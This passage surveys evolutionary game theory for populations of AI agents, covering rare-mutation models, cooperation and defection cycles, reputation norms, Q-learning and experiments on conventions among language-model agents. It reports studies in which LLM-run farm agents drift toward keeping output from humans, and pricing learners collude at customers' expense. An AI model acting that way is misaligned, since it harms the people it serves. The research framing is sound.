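| 10 agents | 0.716 | 0.061 | 0.223 |
| 50 agents | 0.082 | 0.0 | 0.918 |

A group of ten thus spends most of its time in the convention that gives each agent a payoff of 1, while a group of 50 spends most of its time in the one that gives 4. This is again partly because agents do not meet themselves. A player of strategy 3 therefore misses a partner with whom it would get 4, while a player of strategy 1 misses one with whom it would get only 1. This handicap for strategy 3 stays about the same size as the group grows, but the advantage strategy 3 has once it is common builds up with every additional agent.

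The tree formula from the previous section also gives the shares here, except that every arrow now requires a single mutation. All three trees for each convention therefore contribute, each weighted by the fixation probabilities along its arrows. For the same reason, the relative frequency of different mutations affects the result.

### Copying compared with best responses

The theorem does not cover the models of Young or of Mailath and colleagues, in which no single mutation can overturn a convention. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, add that agents who best-respond can revive a strategy nobody uses, but agents who copy cannot. Their large-population results cover the Moran process, the Fermi rule and an older model by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson.

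In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) describe agents who drop a strategy when its payoff, plus random noise, falls short of what they aspire to. These agents then copy a random member of the population, with an occasional mutation. One mutation is enough to leave a uniform state, and noisy learning can then spread the new strategy. In their example with 100 agents, the risk-dominant strategy becomes a best response when a third of an agent's opponents play it. At a mutation rate of 0.1 per cent, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods in the best-response model and about 300,000 in theirs. When mutations are very rare, halving the rate doubles the wait under noisy learning but multiplies it by more than eight billion under best responses.

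A best-responding population leaves a convention by jumping over its basin of attraction, so only the width of the basin matters. A copying population has to move through the basin against the tendency to copy more successful agents, so the strength of that tendency matters too. In the Share-or-Guard game, β sets this strength. With 100 agents at x = 1, a lone Sharer among Guards takes over about once in 2,000 attempts if β is 0.1, but only once in about 3 × 10¹⁸ if β is 1. If one such mutant arrived each week and never overlapped with another, the average wait would be about 40 years in the first case and about 3 × 10¹⁸ weeks in the second, which is still far shorter than the 10⁵⁴ weeks calculated for best responses. Copying therefore makes selection between conventions practical for a large fleet only if agents often copy others who do slightly worse.

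Noisy learning can also favour the convention with the higher payoff when best-response learning would not. In one of Binmore and Samuelson's examples, an agent playing X never drops its strategy when everyone else plays X, and drops it with probability 0.75 when everyone else plays Y. For an agent playing Y, the probabilities are 0.25 among X players and 0.5 among Y players. X and Y do equally well on average against a partner who chooses between them by coin flip, so neither is risk-dominant. The odds in favour of all-X, the convention with the higher payoff, still grow roughly like (4/3)^N, which for 100 agents is about three trillion to one, because agents in the X convention hardly ever drop their strategy, while stray Y players among them often do. All-X remains favoured even if a small change to the payoffs makes Y risk-dominant.

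This result favours cooperation, but it depends on how agents learn. In Share-or-Guard, the Moran process with w = 1 instead favoured guarding at a value of x where sharing is risk-dominant. To predict a fleet's convention, one would have to know how its users decide when to abandon a set-up and whom to copy.

### How rare is rare enough?

The theorem holds in the limit as the mutation rate goes to zero, but real mutation rates are positive. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, worked out how far off the approximation can be under the Fermi rule with two strategies. They measure the error by the total variation distance. This is half the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the true and approximate shares of time spent in each state. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no states in common.

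For games without stable coexistence, including Share-or-Guard, they found that a mutation rate well below 1/(N ln N) is enough. The rate is the number of mutations per review, where a review is an occasion on which an agent reconsiders its strategy. For 100 agents, 1/(N ln N) is about 0.2 per cent, and for ten it is about 4 per cent.

These figures indicate a scale but do not guarantee accuracy, because the permitted mutation rate shrinks in proportion to the error one will accept. Without selection, a new mutant's strategy takes about 1,000 reviews on average to die out or take over in a fleet of 100. At a mutation rate of 0.01 per cent, the fleet is mixed about 10 per cent of the time. At 0.2 per cent, new mutants usually arrive before the previous one has died out or taken over, and the approximation fails.

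In a hypothetical fleet of 100 agents, users review their agents' set-ups daily. Each agent gets a new model every six months, independently of the others, and one update in ten changes the agent's strategy. That makes one mutation in about 1,800 reviews, or 0.06 per cent. This rate is below the 0.2 per cent scale, but without selection the fleet would still be mixed much of the time.

The simulation by Willis and colleagues is further from the rare-mutation limit. With 512 users, 1/(N ln N) is about 0.03 per cent, but the two genes together mutate at about 0.5 per cent per user per generation, so a chain of uniform populations would describe the simulation poorly. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that many studies of repeated games nonetheless assume vanishingly small mutation rates, and that many of them never vary the rate.

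The mutation rate must be far lower in a coexistence game, such as the earlier capacity game, where agents do better by doing the opposite of the crowd. The approximation can be good only if the rate is below a bound of order e^(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 agents. Copying keeps pulling the population back towards a mixture, so it takes extremely long to become uniform, and another mutation nearly always comes first. Binmore and Samuelson point out that if the mutation rate goes to zero first, the model predicts a uniform population, merely because one strategy eventually dies out by accident and cannot return. If the population grows large first, the model predicts the mixture. They consider the mixture more useful as a prediction, which seems right for a large fleet.

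### Farms run by language models

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies the rare-mutation formula to a population of AI agents that run farms. The agents trade with one another, can send some of their output to humans, and invest the rest in expansion, which creates more copies of them. An "enforcer" sends a share s to humans and refuses to trade with anyone who does not follow the same rule, while a selfish agent keeps everything. Each type can therefore trade only with its own, and each trade adds 1 − s to an enforcer's growth and 1 to a selfish agent's.

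This has the same structure as the dormitory with two computer systems. A few selfish mutants among enforcers find hardly anyone to trade with and die out, so enforcement is stable by the usual test. But in the rare-mutation limit, the odds of all-enforcer to all-selfish are (1 − s)^(N−1) to 1, where s is the share of output that enforcers give away and N is the number of agents. If enforcers give away half their output, the odds are 1 to 512 for ten agents. Selfishness gives the agents higher payoffs, and the humans who lose by it are not players in the game. A convention that counts as cooperative among agents can therefore be bad for the people they are supposed to serve.

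Chassang also simulated 100 farms in which a language model made the decisions, guided by a short list of written principles. When all the agents started as enforcers, humans received 27 per cent of the output over 100 rounds, compared with 14 per cent when the agents started out generous but traded with anyone. By the last 20 rounds, the human share had fallen to around 6 per cent across the different starting rules. With "pragmatic" enforcers, which relax their demands when cooperation is low, humans received 33 per cent over the whole run, although their share still declined over time.

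The collapse is in the direction the theory predicts, but it cannot test the theory's numbers because the mutation rate was too high. In every round, each farm had a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, which is more than a hundred times the 0.2 per cent scale for 100 agents. Chassang chose high rates of mutation and replacement to make the simulation cheaper.

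### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou et al., 2019) uses the rare-mutation limit to rank AI agents that play games against one another. Each agent, such as a version of the Go program AlphaGo, counts as a strategy, and its payoffs are its results against the others. In the model, each player's role in the game has a population of m individuals, who copy others in their own population by the Fermi rule, with α in place of β. Mutations are so rare that at most one population at a time contains more than one strategy.

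A mutant then faces opponents from uniform populations, so its payoff advantage u over its own population does not change as its strategy spreads. The sum in the fixation formula simplifies to

ρ = (1 − e^(−αu)) / (1 − e^(−mαu)), or 1/m if u = 0.

These probabilities define a Markov chain over all combinations of strategies, and the ranking orders the combinations by the share of time the chain spends in each over the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy gets a third. The method is therefore useful when no simple order of strength exists because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The team applied it to versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero and to agents that play poker and simulated football. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) used it to compare combinations of policies, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large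 Language Models* (2026) used a ranking based on it for game-playing algorithms that language models helped discover.

Rare mutation is only a calculating device here, since Go programs don't mutate into one another, so a high rank doesn't predict which convention a fleet will keep. Share-or-Guard at x = 1 shows how far rank and outcome can differ. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the version with a separate population for each player favours sharing by about 134 to 1. Omidshafiei and colleagues also describe a single-population version, which favours guarding by about the same ratio. In that version, the two individuals being compared play only each other. When a Sharer meets a Guard, the Sharer gets 0 and the Guard gets 1, so the calculation omits the 4 that Sharers earn from one another.

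## When does the theory favour cooperation?

The theory is least favourable to cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma (the Share-or-Guard game with x = 5), where every state lies in the basin of all-guard. If agents play best responses, no number of mutations can establish sharing. Even if all 100 agents mutated into Sharers at once, they would return to guarding as soon as they reconsidered.

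Copying changes this only slightly. An all-share fleet now lasts until a mutant appears, but for ten agents that use the Fermi rule, the payoff differences at x = 5 add up to −17. The long-run odds therefore favour all-guard by about 5 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 24 million to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the fleet still shares about 15 per cent of the time, but only because selection is weak enough for chance to have a large effect.

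### Stag hunts and chance meetings

When x is below 4, the game is a kind of stag hunt, and the earlier calculations for large fleets favour sharing only if it is risk-dominant, which happens when x is below about 2.

There is an exception that depends on how many partners an agent meets before it reconsiders its strategy. *Stochastic stability in three-player games* (Kamiński, Miękisz and Zaborowski, 2018) builds on a model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which agents meet one random partner per period. More agents then adopt the strategy that had the higher average payoff in that period. That model selects the convention with the higher payoff, even if the other one is risk-dominant.

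The Share-or-Guard game at x = 3 shows why. Suppose that two of 100 Guards mutate into Sharers and meet each other. They earn 4 each while the Guards earn 2, so sharing gains followers and, with more lucky pairings, can take over after only two mutations. If k of 100 Sharers instead mutate into Guards, they lower the Sharers' average most when each meets a Sharer. The Guards then earn 3, and the Sharers average 4(100 − 2k)/(100 − k), which falls below 3 only when k is at least 21. Because guarding needs more mutations to take over than sharing does, sharing is stochastically stable at this temptation, even though best-responding agents would end up guarding.

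The number of players matters too. In a stag hunt for three, a stag gives each hunter 2 if all three take part, and a hare gives 1. In a population of just three, one mutation ends stag hunting and restoring it takes three, so hare hunting prevails. In a larger population, three mutants can still restore stag hunting if they land in the same group, but as the population grows, it takes more hare hunters to lower the remaining stag hunters' average payoff enough to end it. By the same arithmetic as above, stag hunting prevails in populations of 15 or more.

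Assistants on a shared service probably can't reach cooperation this way. An assistant may deal with thousands of others before its user reviews the set-up, so its results reflect the whole fleet rather than one lucky meeting. Kamiński and colleagues note that with many matches per period, their model behaves like Mailath and colleagues' model, which selects the risk-dominant convention.

### The one-third law

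The fixation probability of a single cooperator shows how easily cooperation can start in a fleet that has none, which long-run shares of time do not. The baseline for a fleet of N agents is 1/N, the probability if payoffs made no difference. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives a rule for two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves. In a large population under weak selection, a lone mutant's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N if its strategy starts to earn the higher payoff before a third of the population uses it.

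The rule follows from the formula for the fixation probability, φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …). When β is small, γᵢ is about 1 − βDᵢ, where Dᵢ is how much more a mutant earns than a resident when there are i mutants. The product of the first k factors is then about 1 − β(D₁ + … + D_k). Adding up all N terms shows that φ₁ exceeds 1/N when

(N − 1)D₁ + (N − 2)D₂ + … + D_N₋₁ > 0.

The early differences have the largest weights because D₁ appears in every product and D_N₋₁ only in the last. In a two-strategy game, Dᵢ changes by the same amount with each additional mutant, so the weighted sum has the same sign as D at the weighted average of i, which is (N + 1)/3. The mutants must therefore earn more than the residents when they make up about a third of the population.

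The long-run odds between two conventions depend on the same differences without the weights, so the average of i is N/2. This is why risk dominance depends on which strategy does better at a frequency of one half, while the one-third law is evaluated at one third.

Sharing fails the stricter test because its threshold, 2/(6 − x), is below 1/3 only if x is negative. In a large fleet under weak selection, a lone Sharer therefore takes over less often than chance whenever the temptation x is positive. A lone Guard takes over more often than chance only when x is above 3. Between 0 and 3, both conventions resist replacement, but the fleet can still spend most of its time sharing in the long run if lone Guards take over even less often than lone Sharers. This happened in the earlier calculation for ten agents at x = 1 and β = 0.1.

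Cooperation is much easier to establish when the same partners meet repeatedly. Nowak and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 14 and the tit-for-tat player earns 9. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more than defection once about 6 per cent of the population uses it, which is far below one third.

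Tit-for-tat needs more than two rounds to be stable against defectors. For a single tit-for-tat mutant to have a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant, it needs more than three rounds in a large population and at least seven in a population of four. Cooperation has difficulty starting in very small groups because a cooperator's help goes to a large share of its competitors. It also has difficulty in very large groups unless selection is extremely weak, because at any fixed strength of selection, the chance of replacing a stable convention goes to zero as the population grows.

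### Cycles of cooperation and defection

A population that reaches tit-for-tat eventually leaves it. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, added a third strategy, always-cooperate, and studied copying with mutation in a finite population. The population moves from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate, and back to always-defect. Always-defect is the game's only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one where any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. Even so, the population can spend practically all its time in tit-for-tat.

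We can see how this works by applying the rare-mutation method from the previous section to the ten-round game above. The row player's average payoffs per round are as follows:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

If agents copy by the Fermi rule with β = 1, and all mutations are equally likely and very rare, solving the three-state Markov chain gives the following results.

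| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors | 19% | 4.4% | 0.08% |
| Chance that a lone unconditional cooperator takes over from tit-for-tat | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a lone defector takes over from unconditional cooperators | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Long-run time in tit-for-tat | 64% | 81% | 45% |
| Long-run time in always-cooperate | 6% | 1% | 0.05% |
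| Long-run time in always-defect | 30% | 18% | 55% |

Tit-for-tat does best in the fleet of 100. In a smaller fleet, unconditional cooperators replace it by chance more often. In a much larger one, tit-for-tat rarely exceeds the 6 per cent share it needs to increase relative to defectors.

These figures somewhat overstate how much selection favours cooperation. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that two of the three strategies always cooperate with their own kind. Without any selection, a population would therefore cooperate two thirds of the time. The 70 per cent in the fleet of ten is barely above that baseline, but the 82 per cent in the fleet of 100 is clearly above it. For this reason, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* makes an unbiased set of strategies its first principle for building such models.

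García and Traulsen repeated the analysis with all eight strategies that consist of a first move and a reply to each of the partner's two possible previous moves. Only two of these cooperate with their own kind from start to finish. Tit-for-tat still won over a wide range of selection strengths, and always-defect won only when selection was very strong. But the result depended on every mutation being equally likely. When a mutation could change only one of the three elements of a strategy, always-defect won at much weaker selection. Tit-for-tat differs from always-defect in two elements, so no single mutation can turn always-defect into tit-for-tat.

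Cooperation also depends on how strategies respond to mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident breaks the cycle. Win-stay, lose-shift avoids this by repeating its last move after a good payoff and changing it after a bad one. When two players using this strategy cooperate and one defects by accident, that player defects again and the other switches to defecting. Both then get the low payoff for mutual defection and return to cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift also keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator after defecting by accident, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread among its users by neutral drift.

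*Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007) compared all four strategies in a population whose members make mistakes. Always-defect prevails if the benefit of cooperation is below a critical value, and win-stay, lose-shift prevails above it. Tit-for-tat never prevails, but its presence lowers the critical value. The critical value exists because a permanent defector gets the highest payoff against a win-stay, lose-shift player in every other round. With the payoffs used here, the defector would average (5 + 1)/2 = 3 in a long game, the same as each player earns when both cooperate.

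### Indirect invasion

Defectors almost never displace tit-for-tat directly. In the fleet of ten, a lone defector among tit-for-tat players has a 0.08 per cent chance of taking over. Nearly all collapses happen in two stages, which García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call an indirect invasion. Unconditional cooperators first spread by chance alone, since they earn the same as tit-for-tat players when nobody defects. Once they are common enough, a defector can profit by exploiting them.

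In a fleet of 100, one agent defects and the other 99 are a mixture of the two cooperative types. If m of the 99 cooperate unconditionally, the defector averages (5m + 1.4(99 − m))/99 per round. A tit-for-tat player averages 2.98, because it sustains cooperation with everyone except the defector.

| Unconditional cooperators among the other 99 | Cooperation rate before the defector appears | Payoff of the defector | Does defecting pay? |
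|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.40 | No |
| 30 | 100% | 2.49 | No |
| 44 | 100% | 3.00 | Barely |
| 60 | 100% | 3.58 | Yes |
| 99 | 100% | 5.00 | Yes |

The cooperation rate is perfect in every row, but the fleet can repel a defector only in the first two. An operator who only counts successful dealings would therefore miss the loss of stability. To detect it, the operator would have to observe how agents react to a defection, for instance by having a test agent defect.

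Cooperation can recover even after defectors spread. Suppose that defectors have replaced all the unconditional cooperators in a population of 100 agents, leaving 60 defectors and 40 tit-for-tat players. The tit-for-tat players then earn an average of 1.73 and the defectors 1.16, so cooperation recovers. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors only when there are at least eight of them among the 100 agents. The danger to cooperation is therefore greatest when retaliation has almost died out in a fleet before the first defector arrives.

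García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe from indirect invasion if agents can use any strategy. For every equilibrium, cooperative or not, some mutant does equally well and allows a second mutant to invade that could not have done so alone. Populations therefore keep moving between different levels of cooperation. The result holds however sophisticated the strategies are, so they argue that cleverer agents would not end the cycles. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on which mutations occur than on how clever the agents are.

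The result concerns what can happen given unlimited time and unlimited strategies, not how long a cooperative phase lasts. In the fleet of 100, an unconditional cooperator takes over from tit-for-tat only once in 100 attempts, and the attempts are far apart when mutations are rare.

### Reputation

Tit-for-tat requires agents to recognise their partners, which anonymous assistants cannot do. But if each agent had a public reputation, strangers could reward it for helping others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Whether this works depends on the social norm, the rule observers use to turn an action into a good or bad reputation.

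*Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) compares norms in the rare-mutation limit. One agent at a time can give up 1 unit of payoff so that another gains 5. Agents may always help, never help, help only those in good standing (discriminators), or help only those in bad standing. Reputations settle quickly and determine the payoffs, and agents then copy one another by the Fermi rule. Four norms produce noticeable cooperation.

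| Norm | Helped a good agent | Refused a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |

Stern judging led to the most cooperation at every population size in the comparison. Simple standing did worse in small populations and caught up in large ones. The weakness of simple standing is that unconditional cooperators always keep a good reputation, so discriminators cannot single them out. Under stern judging, an agent that helps someone with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation itself, and discriminators then refuse to help it. This prevents the spread of unconditional cooperators that undermines tit-for-tat.

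Under simple standing, mistakes can help give discriminators an advantage over unconditional helpers. If attempts to help never fail, everyone is in good standing and the two strategies behave identically. When some attempts fail, a few agents are always in bad standing, and discriminators benefit because they don't waste help on them as unconditional helpers do. Santos and colleagues found that such errors raised cooperation under simple standing but lowered it under shunning, where bad reputations are already too common. Errors in reading another agent's reputation reduced cooperation under all the norms.

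Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) ran a much larger search in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. They combined 16 strategies with 65,536 norms to make 1,048,576 "moral systems", and tested each in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games (where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate). Of the systems, 1,024 were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and the norm gives a good reputation to exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes.

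They proved that, among the systems where residents nearly always cooperate and stay in good standing, only 256 are stable in every one of these games when errors become vanishingly rare. All 256 use a "contrite" strategy, under which an agent in bad standing cooperates to make amends. Contrition is necessary only because of certain snowdrift games, where a contrite mutant can outperform plain discriminators. When two plain discriminators in bad standing meet, both defect, and the norm returns them to good standing. A contrite mutant cooperates instead and takes two rounds to recover, getting the payoff of a lone cooperator in both. Over the same two rounds, the resident gets the payoff for mutual defection once and for mutual cooperation once. In Share-or-Guard, the mutant's total is 0 and the resident's is 6, so plain discriminators are safe from this mutant.

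Four of the eight best-known norm and strategy pairs from earlier research approve of cooperation with a bad partner, and Peña and colleagues also found that unconditional cooperators can invade all four in some stag hunts. They tested whether mutants can invade a uniform population but did not calculate long-run shares of time as Santos and colleagues did, so their results show which systems resist mutants, not how often a population would reach them. Both studies assume that everyone shares the same record of reputations. To meet that assumption on the shared service, the provider would have to give assistants lasting identities and publish such a record.

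### When more mutation helps

So far mutations have mostly threatened cooperation, but a fleet stuck in defection needs them to escape. If mutations are very rare, a lone tit-for-tat player usually dies out before the next one arrives, whereas more frequent mutations mean that several are present at once and can benefit from meeting one another.

In the ten-round game with β = 1, a rough calculation for a very large fleet suggests that defection stops being stable once agents switch at random to one of the other two strategies in more than about 0.2 per cent of reviews. Above that rate, new tit-for-tat players appear among the defectors faster than copying removes them, and their share grows past the 6 per cent they need. The same mutations also keep producing defectors and unconditional cooperators, so they do not make cooperation permanent. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*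 (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title for a repeated game in which cooperating means giving something up to benefit the partner. Santos and colleagues likewise found that simple standing and image scoring gain from frequent mutation.

In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 agents to find the mutation rate that best supports cooperation. Before each encounter, an agent could send a free, non-binding signal that it intended to cooperate. Without mutation, most runs ended in nearly full defection or nearly full cooperation. On networks where agents had about four neighbours, average cooperation peaked when agents picked a random strategy in about one update in 1,000. At higher rates, cooperation fell, then rose towards 50 per cent as behaviour became random.

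Occasional mutation raised cooperation on networks by breaking up clusters of defectors while leaving clusters of cooperators intact. When everyone could meet everyone, there were no such clusters, and mutation barely raised cooperation. The assistants meet at random, so the best mutation rate on a network is a poor guide for them. The tit-for-tat calculation applies without a network, but only if agents meet the same partners repeatedly.

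### Learning algorithms

In all these models, agents change by copying or by working out a best response. A program can also learn from its own payoffs. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of each action's long-run payoff. It usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. This exploration serves as mutation. After each round, the program moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the payoff it received.

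Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that when two such learners have no memory of earlier rounds, the only stochastically stable outcome as ε goes to zero is the game's strict equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual defection. The result holds for a class of symmetric games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition between firms, and it extends a result that Arthur Dolgopolov had proved for the prisoner's dilemma alone.

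The proof uses the tree method. From every other resting point, the learners can reach the equilibrium through a series of single explorations, no two of which have to happen at the same time. For example, suppose two learners are both sharing in Share-or-Guard at x = 5. They value sharing at 4 and guarding at 2, ignore the future, and move their estimates halfway towards each new payoff. One of them tries guarding and gets 5, which raises its estimate for guarding to 3.5. It goes back to sharing, but the estimate stays at 3.5 until it tries guarding again. The next try raises the estimate to 4.25, above the value of sharing, so the learner switches to guarding. Its partner now gets 0 from sharing and soon stops sharing too. This resembles Ellison's example of a mouse evolving into a bat, where the second mutation is much easier to wait for because the first survives.

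Xu and Zhao conclude that when memoryless pricing algorithms keep prices high in simulations, they have not explored enough to find the equilibrium. In their simulations with a small constant ε, learners reached the equilibrium when they weighted future payoffs below about 0.75. The theorem assumes that all random tries are equally likely. Learners that instead try actions less often when those actions lower their payoff can end up cooperating even in the prisoner's dilemma.

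Share-or-Guard belongs to this class only when x is at least 4, so the theorem does not cover a real choice between two conventions. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies that case with a learner that plays against a copy of itself. At x = 3 and ε = 0.1, its formulas give sharing an advantage of 0.85 when both copies normally share, and guarding an advantage of 1.85 when both normally guard. Both conventions are therefore stable against small disturbances. The paper also derives a condition on the payoffs under which cooperation is the convention that lasts as the noise in learning goes to zero.

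Learners that remember the previous round can cooperate even in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) had two such learners play the game repeatedly with ε held constant, so that learning never settled. They measured the share of time the pair spent in each combination of strategies. Three strategies can form an equilibrium when both learners use the same one: always-defect, win-stay-lose-shift, and a grim strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

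They prove only that, if learning is slow enough, the pair keeps returning to every combination in which each strategy is a best response to something. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the shares of time spent in each combination converge to a single stationary distribution. To predict whether cooperation or defection gets the larger share, they use a heuristic. A learner abandons a strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of its Q-values, which happens more easily when the values are close together. The equilibrium with the larger gap between Q-values should therefore last longer.

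We can apply this reasoning to Share-or-Guard at x = 5, ignoring exploration and weighting the next round at 0.95. Among permanent Guards, a player who shares once loses 2. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who guards once gains 1 immediately but lowers their next-round payoff from 4 to 2, for a net loss of 0.9. The loss from deviating is larger under defection, so defection should dominate. If the payoff for mutual guarding were only 1, the losses would be 1 and 1.85, and cooperation should dominate.

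In simulations, the exact version of this rule separated the two outcomes well, with scores between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect classification. Meylahn and Schäfer tested it only where the shares of time had stabilised within the simulated period. Whether they stabilise in that period depends mainly on how fast the programs learn and how often they explore. The payoffs cover only the outcomes for the two players. If the learners are sellers that set prices, "cooperation" means they keep prices high at their customers' expense.

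## How fast do AI agents form conventions, and how many dissenters overturn one?

Applying these results to a fleet requires knowing how quickly its agents adjust to one another and how large the basins of its conventions are, meaning how many dissenters it takes to overturn one. Since 2025, researchers have measured both in populations of language models, mostly with a simple coordination task called the naming game.

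### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with 24 agents that all used the same model. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names matched, both got 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained these payoffs, an instruction to maximise its own points and a record of its last five interactions. The prompt did not mention a wider population, so agents had no incentive to agree with anyone except their current partner.

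Suppose agents choose between two names, and a share p of them uses the first. The first name then earns 100p − 50(1 − p) on average, and the second earns 100(1 − p) − 50p. These payoffs are equal at p = 1/2, so neither name is risk-dominant. If agents played exact best responses, the two basins of attraction would be the same size. Any difference in size must therefore come from the agents' response rule.

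In tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, populations of every model came to agree on a single name. All but the oldest model did so by the 15th population round, after at most a few dozen interactions per agent. Populations of 200 agents needed about as many rounds. Once a population had settled on a name by itself, it kept that name.

Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the dynamics differ between models and self-organise in ways that memorisation would not explain.

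*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides some evidence for a middle position. It tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Six of them reached a convention within 50 interactions, or about four per agent, which was the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five populations with complete records, the agents matched in each of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. But all the agents had seen the list in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these five populations still settled on a common name but needed 75 to 129 interactions. The agents therefore started with a shared preference for certain letters and negotiated the rest. They might take longer to form a convention when they have no such preference, such as how long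 to wait before retrying a request.

### How agents respond to what they remember

Ashery and colleagues also looked at individual choices in a version with only two names, Q and M. These are the probabilities for Llama 3.1 70B:

| What the agent remembers | Chance that it picks M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% |
| Both picked M | 99.0% |
| Both picked Q | 0.3% |
| It picked Q, partner picked M | 95.1% |
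| It picked M, partner picked Q | 0.5% |
| It picked Q and partner M, then it picked M and partner Q | 54.9% |
| It picked M and partner Q, then it picked Q and partner M | 84.8% |

After a match, the agent repeats the name 99.4 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, it switches to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time. Both are best responses to the one partner it has met so far. In the last two rows, the agent has seen one partner use each name, and the payoffs favour neither name. It then follows its latest partner 85 per cent of the time if that partner picked M, but only 45 per cent if the partner picked Q. This asymmetry is enough to tilt the whole population towards M, although an agent without memories has no clear preference.

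Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, fitted two rules to the choices of agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the first, an agent chooses the best response to how often its recent partners used each name. Under the second, it favours the name that has brought it the best payoffs. The first rule, with some random noise, fitted better at every memory length. This rule is close to the noisy best response that Young, and Mailath and colleagues, assume, so the result gives their models some support in games of this kind.

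### Extracting a response rule from a model

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation in a population of thousands, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted each model's response rule once and then simulated agents that follow it. They limited the game to two words and kept the five-interaction memory. Each interaction has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories of zero to five interactions. The team turned each memory into a prompt and recorded how the model would continue it.

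A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next piece of text. Flint and colleagues kept only the logits of the two allowed words, w₁ and w₂, and converted them into probabilities:

P(word 1) = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)).

T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The team set it to 0.5, so an agent has an 88 per cent chance of choosing a word whose logit is higher by 1, and a 99.97 per cent chance if it is higher by 4. The formula has the same form as the Fermi rule, with logits in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of β. For this game, a table of 1,365 probabilities describes an agent completely, and simulations based on such tables closely matched runs with the models.

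The team did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with eleven word pairs. (All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may respond differently.) Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on "White" or "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 60 per cent with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent with 1,000.

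Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". The winning word also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 converged on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.

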